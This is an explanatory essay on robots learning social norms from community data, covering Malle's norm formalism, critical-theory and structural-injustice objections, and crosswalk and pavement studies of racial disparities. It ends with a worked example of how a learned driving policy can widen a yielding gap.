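# Critical-theory objections to learning norms from social data, and the replies from machine ethics

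## What it means for a machine to learn norms, and what the critics object to

Norm learning is a branch of robotics and machine ethics in which engineers have a machine learn a community's rules of conduct from the community itself, instead of writing every rule down in advance. This could be useful for a robot that carries linen, medicines and messages around a hospital ward. The robot has to knock before entering some rooms but not others, work out whether to ask the patient or the daughter sitting by the bed about lunch, and be quiet at night and perhaps also during the consultant's round. Hospital manuals cover some of this but leave out a good deal, and what suits the nurses on one ward may annoy the nurses on the next.

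A robot might learn a workplace's norms from the people who already work there. In *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015) proposed that any robot meant as a collaborator needs a "norm capacity", the ability to learn, represent, activate and apply social and moral norms. Critics who draw on critical theory, a tradition of social thought that studies power and domination, object that a community's norms may be unjust, and that a machine that learns them will learn the injustice too.

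### What counts as a norm

*Diagnosing Norms*, the opening chapter of Bicchieri's *Norms in the Wild* (2017), defines a social norm as a rule of behaviour that people prefer to follow if they believe both that most people in their reference network follow it and that most people in that network think one ought to follow it. Bicchieri calls the first belief an empirical expectation and the second a normative expectation. The reference network is whoever matters to the person making the choice. For a nurse on a night shift, that probably means the other nurses and the ward manager but not the visitors.

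"Prefer" is used here in a technical sense, to mean what someone would choose, all things considered, rather than what she likes. A nurse may find it silly to knock at the door of a patient who is fast asleep and still prefer to knock, because her colleagues do and she thinks they would disapprove if she didn't.

Many common behaviours on a ward are not norms, even if they look like them. Most of the staff may use the lift by the kitchen because it is nearest, and each of them would still use it if everyone else took the stairs. That is a habit, or, when many people share it for similar reasons, what Bicchieri calls a custom. Everyday preferences are not norms either. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, give the example that many people take milk in their coffee but nobody demands that others do, whereas customers in a coffee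 shop do demand that others queue. A law also differs from a norm, since an institution enacts it and it remains law whether or not anyone expects compliance. The speed limit, for example, is still law on some highways where most drivers exceed it.

A nurse who would knock even if every colleague barged in and none of them cared is following a moral rule, in Bicchieri's terms, because she acts on her own conviction regardless of what others do or think. The same rule can be a social norm for one nurse and a moral rule for another, and an observer who sees both of them knock cannot tell which is which. Bicchieri's rough way to separate such cases is to ask people what they would do if most of their reference network behaved differently.

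*Descriptive norm learning*, the practice in dispute here, means inferring a community's norms from its behaviour, sanctions or stated judgements without asking whether those norms are justified. It is unrelated to Bicchieri's term "descriptive norm", which refers to a pattern that people follow only because others do, with no "ought" attached, such as a fashion for high heels.

### A norm in five parts

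Malle and colleagues, a group at Brown University, put the idea into a form that a computer can store. For them a norm is an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow the instruction and demand of one another, to some degree, that they follow it. Formally, a norm N is a tuple, an ordered list of five items:

N := ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

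With invented values, three norms for the hospital robot might look like this.

| Community S | Context C | Action A | Force D_f | Prevalence P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward nurses | Closed door, no alarm sounding | Knock before entering | +0.8 | 0.95 |
| Ward nurses | Adult patient awake, relative in the room | Put questions to the patient | +0.5 | 0.60 |
| Everyone on the ward | After ten at night | Talk at full volume | −0.7 | 0.90 |

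S is the community, and a norm exists only relative to a community. Surgeons on the same corridor, for example, may walk in without knocking. C is the context, which covers place, time, who is present and their roles. When an alarm sounds, the context changes and the knocking norm no longer applies. A is the action.

D is a "deontic operator", a term from the logic of duty and permission, and marks whether people require, permit or forbid the action. The subscript f gives the force of the demand, from −1 for the strongest prohibition through 0 for mere permission to +1 for the strongest requirement. English words form a rough scale too, on which "suggested" is much weaker than "required" and "frowned upon" is milder than "forbidden". P is the extent to which the community obeys. For a prohibition, as in the last row, P is the share of people who refrain.

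Force and prevalence tend to rise together, but neither can replace the other. In the second row, the nurses broadly agree that they should ask the patient, but on a busy morning four in ten ask the daughter. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, a 2019 conference paper, points out that a norm can remain strongly demanded even as fewer people follow it, and that people may widely follow a weakly demanded norm because it benefits them. A learner seldom knows either number exactly, so Malle and colleagues allow an interval for each. After a week, the robot might place the force of the knocking norm between +0.5 and +0.9.

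The force values matter when norms conflict. If a patient falls at two in the morning, the robot must either call for help or stay quiet. The same paper describes an algorithm by Kasenberg and Scheutz that handles such cases by obeying as many norms as possible and adding up a penalty for each violation, with a higher penalty for a stronger norm. The norm of calling for help, with a force at or near +1, outweighs the norm of quiet, at −0.7, so the robot calls out. An error in a force value can therefore change what the robot does.

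The tuple differs slightly from Bicchieri's definition. Hers concerns what people *believe* others do and think, while Malle and colleagues refer to what people in fact do and demand. Each nurse on a ward might privately think bedside talk at night is harmless but wrongly believe that the others mind. They would all whisper, and a robot that measured only the whispering would not detect that none of them wanted it.

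### What the data can and cannot show

A robot can learn its values from what people do, how they react to one another, and what they say.

Behaviour is plentiful and good evidence of prevalence, at least where people have to do something. A learner can infer very little about prohibitions from it, because complying with a prohibition usually leaves nothing to see. It also doesn't distinguish what people must do from what they want to do. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* gives the example of a hot beach where many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only the queuing follows a norm. One clue is that people queue in much the same way but eat ice cream in many different ways. Others are that queuing inconveniences the person who does it and benefits other people. To use these last clues, a machine would have to infer people's goals and compare what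 they did with what they gave up, which no existing algorithm could do, according to the 2019 paper.

Inverse reinforcement learning, a popular technique, has a related problem. An algorithm observes how people act and what rewards and punishments they receive, then infers the values that would explain their behavior. Without extra information, it cannot tell that some norms apply only to certain people. In a classroom, it would infer that the teacher keeps breaking the rules. On the ward, it might infer that the surgeon who never knocks is violating a norm, or that knocking hardly matters.

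Sanctions are better evidence that a norm exists. When a nurse snaps at a colleague for shouting at midnight, the learner can tell that shouting is prohibited and, from how sharply she snaps, roughly how strong the prohibition is. But the learner sees disapproval only after someone breaks the norm, and disapproval is rarer in communities where almost everyone complies, which are the very places where one would like to train a robot. People are also rarely praised for doing what they should, so praise gives little evidence of what is required. Finally, the evidence is biased toward people who are able to object. A senior doctor can rebuke a porter, but a sedated patient cannot rebuke anyone, so a count of rebukes will underrepresent what the patient minded.

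Stated judgements, such as signs, instructions and answers to survey questions, are the most direct of the three sources and the only one in which people can put the force of a norm into words. But signs and spoken rules are rare, and they leave the context vague. A robot that reads "Quiet please" can't tell from the sign whether to silence a medication alert. Surveys fill some of the gaps, and Malle and colleagues use them to assemble a first list of norms, but the results depend on how good the questions are. Bicchieri imagines two women who agree that a wife should refrain from adultery, one because she thinks adulterers always get caught and the other because she thinks adultery is a breach of trust. New information about the chances of getting caught would change only the first woman's answer. A questionnaire also has to separate what respondents think from what they believe their neighbours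 think, since the second belief is what sustains a social norm.

### Describing a norm and endorsing it

The table has no column for whether a norm is good, because the definitions are meant to identify norms of every kind. One of Bicchieri's examples is the expectation among white Southerners in the United States that Black people should take menial jobs, which helped to support a system that favoured whites. It was a social norm by her definition, but classifying it as one doesn't mean approving of it. People can also follow a norm without endorsing it. In another of her examples, a mother beats her child because the other parents beat theirs and would look down on her if she didn't, though she may dislike hitting the child so hard.

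Malle and colleagues open their paper by describing norms as rules that members of a community are expected to follow "for the benefit of the community as a whole". Nothing in the five-part tuple corresponds to that phrase. The generalisation is also doubtful, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* reports that many norms persist although they are inefficient and even widely unpopular. A reader who assumes the phrase applies to the formalism will suppose that a robot that scores well on D_f and P is behaving well, which the formalism does not support.

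A robot also acts on the norms it records, and the critics' case depends on this. A sociologist who records that nurses put their questions to the daughter can publish the finding and leave the ward as it was, but a robot that records the same thing then puts its own question to the daughter. It can take part in the practice without approving of it, and by installing it the hospital has added one more participant.

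### Critical theory, from Horkheimer to computing

Critical theory goes back to the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists that included Max Horkheimer, Theodor Adorno and Herbert Marcuse. In *Traditionelle und kritische Theorie*, Horkheimer (1937) contrasted traditional theory with critical theory. Traditional theory, practised in physics and imitated in sociology, fits facts into an orderly system of propositions and, according to the paper's English abstract, regards interests and purposes as given. According to the English translation, *Traditional and Critical Theory* (2002), the scholar's work helps to conserve and renew the existing state of affairs, even though he may believe that he serves truth or progress. Critical theory makes society itself its object. It treats the division of labour and class differences as products of human action, which people could therefore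 decide to change, and it is "wholly distrustful of the rules of conduct" that present society supplies to its members. It seeks more than the removal of particular abuses, because it sees them as bound up with the way society is organised. Its aim is emancipation, in which people are freed from domination and able to direct their common life by reason. Horkheimer allowed that traditional theory could serve a more just society as well as the present one.

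Scholars of algorithmic justice, who study how computer systems treat groups with little power, adopted this aim and drew on a wider range of thinkers. In *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices*, Mitra (2026) writes about information retrieval, the field behind search engines and recommender systems, and counts feminist, decolonial and anti-racist thought as critical theory alongside the Frankfurt School. He draws on D'Ignazio and Klein on feminism and data, and Mohamed and colleagues on decolonial approaches to AI, among others. He contrasts a "liberal" frame, concerned with whether a system has good attributes such as fairness or transparency, with a "critical" one, concerned with whether it helps to bring about a society without domination. If an image search for "CEO" returns few women or people of colour, a liberal engineer would adjust the ranking, whereas Mitra suggests using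 part of the results page to teach how gendered and racial labour came to be erased and undervalued. His suggestion may be impractical, but it addresses a very different question from whether a model has estimated P correctly.

### Three arguments against descriptive norm learning

Suppose the nurses on the ward usually ask patients questions directly, but ask the companion instead when the patient uses a wheelchair. No one means to slight the patient, and the companions have come to expect to be asked. A descriptive learner will record this pattern as another norm, with the wheelchair as part of the context. Critics can object to this in three ways.

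The *reproduction argument* is that a system trained on unjust practice will repeat it, so the robot will also talk past the patient in the wheelchair. The *naturalization argument* is that presenting learned practice as "the norm" makes an arrangement that people could change look natural or right, which makes it harder to change. The *neutrality argument* is that choosing to learn existing norms is itself a political choice, even when the system's makers present it as plain description.

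All three have roots in Horkheimer, who wrote that science renews the existing order and that individuals accept the limits society prescribes for them as natural. Among recent writers, Mitra cites Noble (2018) for the claim that dominant search platforms codify oppression, and he also argues that research that avoids open political commitments is still political. He is writing about search engines, so applying his argument to a robot on a ward requires further argument. The main defenders of norm learning are Malle, Scheutz and their colleagues in psychology and robotics.

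*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* also rejects the approach the critics attack, learning from observation alone. It recommends a hybrid in which designers install some legal, moral and social norms at the start, and the machine then learns others and updates those it has. This may weaken the reproduction argument if the installed norms include one about speaking to patients directly. It does much less to answer the neutrality argument, because someone has to choose the starting norms, a task the paper assigns to "science".

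The arguments also require different evidence. One can test whether a learner repeats unequal treatment by giving it records from the ward and counting whom it addresses. To test naturalization, one would have to find out whether nurses and patients come to regard the practice as more proper once a machine follows it too. The neutrality argument would stand even if the robot passed both tests, because it concerns a decision the designers made before the robot collected any data.

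## How accepted norms can be unjust when nobody intends harm

The nurses who talk past the patient in the wheelchair mean no harm, but the critics hold that the practice can still be unjust. The best-known account of how this can happen comes from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, and many writers who apply the idea to AI start from her work.

### Sandy looks for a flat

*Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young, 2003) tells the story of Sandy, a white single mother with two children. A developer has bought her run-down building in the city centre and plans to turn it into condominiums. Sandy commutes more than three hours a day by bus to her job as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping mall, so she decides to look for a home nearer work. An agent listens to her, searches diligently and goes out of his way to arrange meetings. But most of the homes near the mall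 are family houses, the few flats are very expensive, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes from work by car, and spends her savings on a down payment for the car. The landlord then asks for three months' rent as a deposit, as landlords there typically do. She doesn't have the money and may become homeless.

Nobody in the story breaks a rule or treats Sandy badly. She isn't at fault, since she has a steady job and spends most of her free time with her children. Her situation isn't bad luck either, because anyone could predict that a city with a healthy market economy and no large-scale non-profit housing will have too few decent cheap homes. The shortage results from the normal actions of renters, buyers, lenders, developers, planners and many others. Young defines structural injustices as harms that come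 to people through structural processes in which many people take part.

Young uses "structure" to mean the rules, routines, resources and physical surroundings that people act within and that their actions maintain or change. Social norms are part of it. Many people in the story's city think the suburbs are more comfortable to live in than the centre. Because they act on this, the suburbs get better schools and shops, while some city neighbourhoods lose people and money and become as uncomfortable as everyone supposed. Sandy shares this common preference, which helps to price her out of the places where she would like to live. Young borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's term "counter-finality" for a collective result that nobody intended, which then becomes part of the circumstances in which people make their next decisions.

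If no landlord in the city were prejudiced, Sandy would still be three months' rent short, so prejudice doesn't explain what happens to her. A faulty dataset doesn't explain it either, because a software agent trained on the city's rental contracts would correctly learn that landlords demand a deposit and that tenants pay it.

Jonathan Wolff, in a chapter of Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), accepts the criticism that Young separated structure from blame too sharply, because powerful people and companies sometimes deliberately set up arrangements that trap others. Sweatshops, another of Young's examples, may be such a case. But Wolff thinks that many harmful structures arise without anyone choosing them, and a search for culprits or bad data will miss these.

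### Four cases that "bias" runs together

Engineers usually call unequal treatment by machines "bias". *Five views on the foundations of data science* calls this perhaps the most useless word in the field, because its meanings run from harmless statistical patterns to racism. In *Conservative AI and social inequality*, the sociologist Mike Zajko (2020) finds two main uses. People call a system biased because it is inaccurate, or because it produces a pattern they find undesirable, even though it may be very accurate. For example, an image search that returns photographs of men for a job that mostly men do is accurate, but many people would still call it biased.

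For a machine that learns norms it helps to divide the cases further, and the hospital ward can supply an example of each.

People may endorse an unjust norm. Suppose staff and families all expect a patient's daughter to stay and help at mealtimes, and think badly of her if she goes back to work, but say nothing when a son leaves at noon. Everyone, including the daughters, may think this is proper. Zajko points out that equal access to paid jobs makes little difference to women if others still expect them to do most of the unpaid work. A robot that fetched the daughter at every meal would add to that work.

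People may also treat others unequally without noticing, in ways they would disown. The nurses might answer the bell more slowly when the patient speaks little English, and be embarrassed if someone showed them the timings. Something similar may happen in writing. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, cite studies in which doctors' notes carried prejudices against African American and LGBT patients. A system trained on such notes will tend to repeat those prejudices.

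People may also apply a fair norm unequally. Asking visitors to leave at eight is reasonable, but the nurse in charge may let a lawyer's family stay and send a cleaner's family home.

Finally, a norm that is harmless in itself may do harm because of the social structure around it. The consultant meets relatives at nine in the morning and turns nobody away, but relatives who work early shifts or live two bus rides away can't come, so some patients have nobody to speak up for them. Sandy's deposit is another example. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a third, an imaginary bank whose algorithm lends less often to members of an ethnic minority. The gap disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history. But discrimination in education, housing and work has lowered the minority's scores on all of these, and its members really are less likely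 to repay.

Better data would help with some of these cases much more than with others.

| Case on the ward | What an accurate record would contain | What better data could repair |
|---|---|---|
| Daughters help at mealtimes | A norm with high force and high prevalence | Nothing, since more data would confirm the norm |
| Slow answers to some patients' bells | A demand for equal promptness, and slower practice with some patients | Much of the problem, if the record includes what nurses think they should do |
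| Visiting hours with favourites | One rule, with exceptions for certain visitors | Part of it, since the record would show who gets the exceptions |
| Relatives' meeting at nine | A norm that everyone accepts | Little, unless someone measures who is missing and changes the time |

Even with the visiting hours, an exception may be deserved, since the lawyer's father may be dying. Somebody has to decide which differences between families matter, and that can't be determined from data about who stayed past eight, however much is collected.

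### Why a picture of the just society is not enough

One might try to settle such questions by working out how a perfectly just ward would run and then moving the robot's behaviour closer to it. This approach resembles ideal theory, which works out the principles of a perfectly just society, often on the assumption that nearly everyone obeys them. In *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology*, the philosopher Charles Mills (2005) criticised ideal theory for relying on "idealization to the exclusion, or at least marginalization, of the actual". He did not object to moral ideals, which his own approach also needed. But a theory based on a society with no history of slavery or conquest offers little help in understanding what slavery and conquest left behind. Mills called ideal theory ideology because people who use it to think about their own society will tend to overlook who has power over whom, which helps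 the powerful keep their position.

Defenders of ideal theory have replied that an idealised model is not a claim about the actual world, so it cannot misdescribe it. Any distortion would then be the fault of people who misuse the model. This may clear the theory, but it offers little reassurance if people building a machine misuse the model.

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, argue that most technical work on fair machine learning is small-scale ideal theory. A researcher starts with an ideal, such as that race should make no difference to a decision, turns it into a metric, and then makes the algorithm as useful as possible while satisfying that metric. Let Ŷ be the algorithm's prediction, A the person's group and Y the true outcome, such as whether a borrower repays. One metric requires that Ŷ be statistically independent of A. Another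 requires independence only among people with the same Y, so the algorithm may treat groups differently if their true outcomes differ. A bank's algorithm could satisfy the second metric but not the first. Researchers can calculate both from the joint distribution of predictions, outcomes, groups and other recorded features, but that distribution doesn't reveal how the groups came to differ. Some metrics use causes, but they require a causal model of how the data arose, which researchers often lack.

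As in political philosophy, this approach can hide some injustices. Fazelpour and Lipton imagine a judge who denies parole to every defendant, whatever the facts. He treats all groups the same, so a metric that only compares groups would not detect the injustice. The same metric would also miss a robot that talked past every patient on the ward, whether or not they used a wheelchair.

An ideal can also suggest the wrong remedy. If a just society would pay no attention to race, that ideal may suggest ending affirmative action now, but it is far from clear that ignoring race today would bring the just society closer. And a theory that assumes everyone does their duty gives little guidance to a decision-maker whose colleagues don't.

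Non-ideal theory starts instead from an actual complaint. Fazelpour and Lipton take their description of it from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who recommends finding out what causes the problem, what can and should be done about it, and who should do it. People still use ideals, but as hypotheses about what might solve the problem, and they should revise them if they don't help.

### Bringing structure into AI

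Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, treat structural injustice as a combination of a structural explanation, of the kind social scientists already use, and a theory of justice. Their main example is an algorithm that hospitals used to select patients with complex needs for special outpatient programmes. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues found that it passed over many Black patients who were just as ill as white patients it selected. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who got the extra help, when they should have made up more than 46%. The algorithm predicted medical spending, and its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. But the American health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the algorithm in effect treated low spending as a sign of good health.

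Himmelreich and Lim consider several explanations for the lower spending. Stereotypes may make staff less responsive to Black patients even when they feel no hostility. In many places Black patients live further from a clinic. They also trust the medical system less, for reasons that remain largely unclear. A reformer needs to know which causes maintain the disadvantage now, and these may differ from the ones that started it. Missing one programme might not affect a patient's health much, but small disadvantages add up.

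They therefore doubt that fairness, in the sense of treating like cases alike, is a sufficient goal. When two job applicants have had very unequal schooling, it is hard to tell whether their cases are alike. Justice may even require treatment that is unfair in this narrow sense, such as preferential hiring.

Lin and Chen redefine AI bias as a form of structural injustice, which exists when AI systems interact with other social factors to make existing inequalities worse. They follow a medical system from the choice of problem through to its use with patients, and find problems even before data collection begins. In the United States, cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, receives 3.4 times as much funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, which is about as severe and mostly affects Black people. A developer who chooses projects based on available funding will probably work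 on cystic fibrosis, and even an unbiased algorithm for diagnosing it would do nothing for patients with sickle cell anaemia.

Lin and Chen also describe a success. Poorer patients and patients of colour report more pain from knee arthritis than doctors can explain from the X-rays. Pierson and colleagues trained a system on a diverse set of X-rays to predict the pain that patients reported instead of doctors' assessments of severity. Its predictions explained much more of the difference in pain. The X-rays had contained the information, but doctors were following guidelines developed decades earlier, mostly from white British patients. Collecting more of the doctors' assessments, however carefully, would not have helped. Lin and Chen conclude that designers should examine what they use as the correct answer.

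Lin and Chen also accept that the right decision may be not to build a system at all. They adopt Young's view of responsibility. The familiar liability model traces a harm to the person who caused it, which rarely works when thousands of people each contributed a little. Young proposes a forward-looking alternative, political responsibility, in which everyone who takes part in the structure must act together to change it. Lin and Chen apply this to executives, engineers, governments and ordinary users, though what each should do depends on how much power and privilege they have.

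The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane begins with the people whom a system hurts. *Algorithmic Injustices* (Birhane and Cummins, 2019) argues that most remedies for algorithmic injustice are technical and fail to focus on the groups that suffer most from it. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), develops an alternative called relational ethics, which she contrasts with the dominant emphasis on rationality. Relational ethics gives priority to the welfare of the most vulnerable and treats concrete knowledge of how marginalised communities live as central to ethics. On the ward, this would probably mean asking patients who use wheelchairs how the staff's habits affect them before deciding whether to have a robot or which norms it should learn.

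These writers differ most over who knows where the injustice lies. Himmelreich and Lim draw mainly on social science and leave open whether people in some social positions have better access to the relevant knowledge. Lin and Chen think that oppressed people know things about oppression that others don't, and want them to work with experts to choose problems and measures. Birhane thinks the inquiry should start with oppressed people's experience. A designer who had read an excellent study of the ward but never spoken to a patient would have made a fair start by Himmelreich and Lim's approach, but hardly any by Birhane's.

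Zajko is more concerned with how a system affects the existing order. He calls AI "conservative" if it preserves existing social, political and economic arrangements and "radical" if it works to disrupt systemic inequality. He says the terms are a simplification and don't refer to political parties. He considers neither approach good or bad in itself, since some of the existing order is worth keeping and radical change can be dangerous. He objects to conservatism as the default because it rules out changes that nobody has considered.

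In Canada, for example, removing every bias from the officials who make decisions about Indigenous people would not remedy the loss of their land or the inferior schools and health care they have received. Treating everyone identically as Canadian citizens would amount to assimilation. Zajko therefore recommends naming the structure responsible, here settler colonialism, and saying what should replace it.

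Descriptive norm learning is conservative in this sense almost by definition, since its aim is to behave as the community already does. That alone is not much of a criticism, because some existing norms, such as knocking on doors and keeping quiet at night, are probably worth conserving.

### Which norms should a designer refuse?

A designer might find this frustrating, because almost any norm helps to sustain some structure and nearly everyone shares the responsibility. If a deposit and a nine o'clock meeting can contribute to injustice, she cannot rule out that a canteen queue can too. Himmelreich and Lim admit that structural injustice is hard to grasp, and that engineers can hardly be expected to identify it alone when even social scientists struggle to. Wolff thinks the concept is valuable but warns that appealing to it can be intellectually lazy.

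He also gives examples of structural harm that may not be unjust. When millions of people start shopping online, many shops lose money, but owners who still make a decent profit have probably not suffered an injustice. Drivers who each choose the quickest route can end up in gridlock. People also disagree about the harder cases. Some would say the bank's algorithm isn't biased, because it correctly predicts who will repay, and *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* argues against imposing an egalitarian account of bias.

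It is best to judge a norm by what it does in a particular place, rather than by a test that considers the norm in isolation. Wolff separates the claims that a social structure exists, that it harms a group, and that the harm is unjust. He suggests that the clearest sign of injustice is that the harm falls on people who are already disadvantaged. Another sign is that it disrupts plans they had good reason to make, as when a family moves somewhere for the bus service and the service is then cut. Some would add that others must benefit, but Wolff doubts that this is always necessary. A designer can combine these signs with Anderson's questions about what causes the problem and who can correct it.

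On the ward, this means the robot can learn to knock, because knocking harms no group. The designer should refuse the norm of talking past patients in wheelchairs, because it deprives an already disadvantaged group of a say in their own care, and the robot would be doing it too. She can also refuse the mealtime norm by having the robot ask sons as often as daughters. The nine o'clock meeting also hurts people who have less to begin with, but a robot that ignored the timetable would help nobody. The consultant can move the meeting, and the designer can help most by showing the hospital which patients' relatives never come.

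This answer works less well for the bank, where people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the result is unjust. Young would judge the result by whether institutions expose people to domination and whether they let everyone develop and use their capacities. But she assumes that Sandy's situation is an injustice, and someone who rejects her standard would need to be given an argument for it.

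## How a norm learner copies unequal treatment: a worked example

A designer can reject an unjust habit only if she knows about it. If she doesn't, her machine will learn and perpetuate it, according to the reproduction argument. The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. In some community, people treat members of one group worse than others, and this is unjust.
2. The records from which a machine learns contain the difference, either directly or through something that tends to go with group membership, such as where people live.
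3. The machine learns to match the records, and nothing in its design corrects the difference.
4. The machine then acts on what it has learned, towards members of the same groups.
5. Therefore the machine will also treat members of that group worse, and this will be unjust too.

Many engineers already accept something like this. Zajko recounts a 2020 Twitter quarrel about a program that added detail to pictures of faces and turned a picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, explained that machine learning systems are biased when their data are biased. Hundreds of people replied, some to support him and others to accuse him of ignoring scholars who had shown that the problem goes beyond data. Zajko adds that developers can use talk of biased data to deflect responsibility, since it places the problem outside their own work, which is the subject of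 the third premise.

Researchers can test whether people treat groups differently in ways a machine could record, and some have done so on ordinary streets. No experiment can establish the first premise's claim that the treatment is unjust.

### Who gets to cross the road

In *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2014) tested whether drivers in Portland, Oregon, stop as readily for Black pedestrians as for white ones. Three Black and three white men took turns crossing a one-way downtown street at a marked crosswalk without traffic lights. The men were in their twenties, had similar heights and builds, and wore identical grey shirts and khaki trousers. As a new group of cars approached, each man stepped up to the kerb, faced the traffic, tried to make eye contact and waited there until a driver clearly yielded. Each man did this 15 times, and 88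 of the 90 trials produced complete data.

On average, 2.02 cars passed a Black pedestrian before one stopped, compared with 0.98 for a white pedestrian. The Black men waited 9.79 seconds and the white men 7.40. Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015) republished the experiment as a journal article under the same title, with 173 drivers instead of 168 but the same main results.

Oregon law requires drivers to stop only once the pedestrian has stepped into the crosswalk, so the experiment measured courtesy rather than obedience to the law. Drivers had to decide quickly and were unlikely to be held to account. Goddard and colleagues would expect unconscious attitudes to have an effect under these conditions, but they could not observe the drivers' attitudes.

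The first car to arrive stopped for the white men in 55.6% of their trials and for the Black men in 48.8% of theirs, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the disparity arose after the first car drove past. Black pedestrians had to let two or more cars go by in 45.2% of trials, compared with 22.2% for white pedestrians. Goddard and colleagues suggest that drivers may have copied the car in front. If so, the drivers were themselves learning from other drivers' behaviour, and a self-driving car that went past a Black pedestrian would give the drivers behind it another example to copy.

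With only three men in each group, one man's traits other than race could have shifted the averages. A follow-up gave more mixed results. Kahn, McMahon and colleagues (2017), in *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, sent both men and women across another Portland street, before and after the city painted a crosswalk there. Before, the first car stopped in only 9 of 319 trials, with little difference by race. With the crosswalk in place, the first car stopped for 59% of white pedestrians and 49% of Black ones. But this time the study found no reliable racial difference in how long people waited or how many cars passed them.

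The city had painted a line well back from the new crosswalk to show drivers where to stop. The follow-up also found that drivers went over this line in 71% of the trials with Black men and 48% of those with white men, a difference the first experiment had not looked for. Only one Black woman completed the trials at the painted crosswalk, so the results for Black women there are weak. In three focus groups, Black residents told the researchers that drivers failed to stop for them or intruded on their space, and that this made walking more stressful.

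*Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (2017) used one white woman and one Black woman as pedestrians in Las Vegas. At a crosswalk in a high-income area, drivers yielded to the Black woman waiting at the kerb 55% of the time and to the white woman 47%, according to Insurance Journal's *Black Pedestrians at Higher Risk Than Whites at Crosswalks* (2017). But once the women were in the road, drivers there were less likely to yield to the Black woman. With only one person per group, neither result is strong evidence.

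These experiments make it likely that drivers in some places treat Black pedestrians worse, but the form and size of the difference vary from street to street. A machine would copy whatever difference was present on the streets it learned from.

### Four inches of pavement

Pedestrians also seem to treat one another differently by race. In 2017 the political scientists Bryce Dietrich and Melissa Sands had two young white men stand talking near the middle of a Manhattan pavement for 15 minutes at a time, and then had two young Black men of similar build and dress do the same. They used the city's traffic cameras to measure how far passers-by kept from each pair. The study came out in 2023. According to a report that year by The Journalist's Resource, a site that covers research, it used 225 minutes of video from a busy spot in Midtown and another 225 from a quieter one on the Upper East Side,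 with 3,552 pedestrians in all.

Pedestrians kept 3.1 to 4.4 inches further from the Black men than from the white men. About 93% of the pedestrians did not appear to be Black, but the rest kept about the same distance from each pair as everyone else did. Sands said the difference adds up for someone who experiences it every time he goes out, while conceding that a few inches may sound trivial.

Frese (2025), in *Report for the Nature Human Behaviour Mass Reproduction Initiative*, reran the analysis and got the same results, which held up under many, but not all, alternative statistical analyses. Legewie, Shiffer-Sebba and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "Seeing racial avoidance on New York City streets"*, tried a similar comparison in Berlin, where pedestrians kept about 5.9 inches further from Muslim bystanders of Middle Eastern descent in jalabiyas, a religious garment, than from white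 bystanders in jeans and T-shirts. But some streets showed the opposite pattern, and whether the overall result was statistically significant depended on the method. The bystanders also differed in both dress and descent, so pedestrians may have been reacting to either.

A delivery robot has to keep some distance from people on the pavement, and footage like this would be a natural source of training data. If the robot could distinguish the two pairs of men, it would learn to give the Black men four more inches of space.

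### Two ways to learn from the same drivers

How much of an inequality a machine copies depends on how it turns its data into actions. An invented example shows this more clearly than real traffic would.

Suppose a town has two equally large groups of pedestrians, A and B. Drivers yield to A pedestrians 60% of the time and to B pedestrians 40% of the time. A company records thousands of these encounters and uses them to teach a self-driving car when to yield.

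The company might fit a logistic choice model, a standard tool for predicting yes-or-no decisions. The model works with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If p is the probability that a driver yields, and B equals 1 for a pedestrian in group B and 0 for one in group A, the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁B

For group A, the odds of yielding are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and b₀ is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. For group B, the odds are 0.4/0.6, and the logarithm is about −0.41. The coefficient b₁ is the change in the logarithm from group A to group B, about −0.81. The odds for a pedestrian in group B are therefore four ninths of those for one in group A.

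So far, the records are accurate and the model describes the town's drivers correctly. But when the model gives a 0.4 probability that a driver would yield to a pedestrian, the car must still either stop or drive on, so the company needs a rule for turning probabilities into actions.

The car could imitate the drivers' frequencies by choosing at random each time, with a 60% chance of yielding to an A pedestrian and a 40% chance of yielding to a B pedestrian. This car, which we will call the imitator, keeps the drivers' 20-point gap exactly.

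The other option is a car that always takes the likelier action, called the maximiser here. This seems more sensible, since few people would want a car that chooses at random at crossings. Drivers are more likely to yield to A pedestrians and to drive on for B pedestrians, so the maximiser yields to all of A and none of B. The gap in yielding rates grows from 20 points to 100. The maximiser is also more accurate than the imitator by the usual measure. It matches what a human driver would have done 60% of the time, compared with 52% for the imitator, whose random choices often differ from the drivers' choices.

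A real car would consider much more than the pedestrian's group, such as its own speed and the distance to the crossing. These factors would decide most encounters, and the group would change the outcome only in close cases. With a coefficient of −0.81, the maximiser would treat two otherwise identical pedestrians differently whenever the predicted probability of yielding to the A pedestrian was between 50% and about 69%. Outside that range, it would yield to both or to neither. The 100-point gap is therefore a worst case that assumes every encounter is close.

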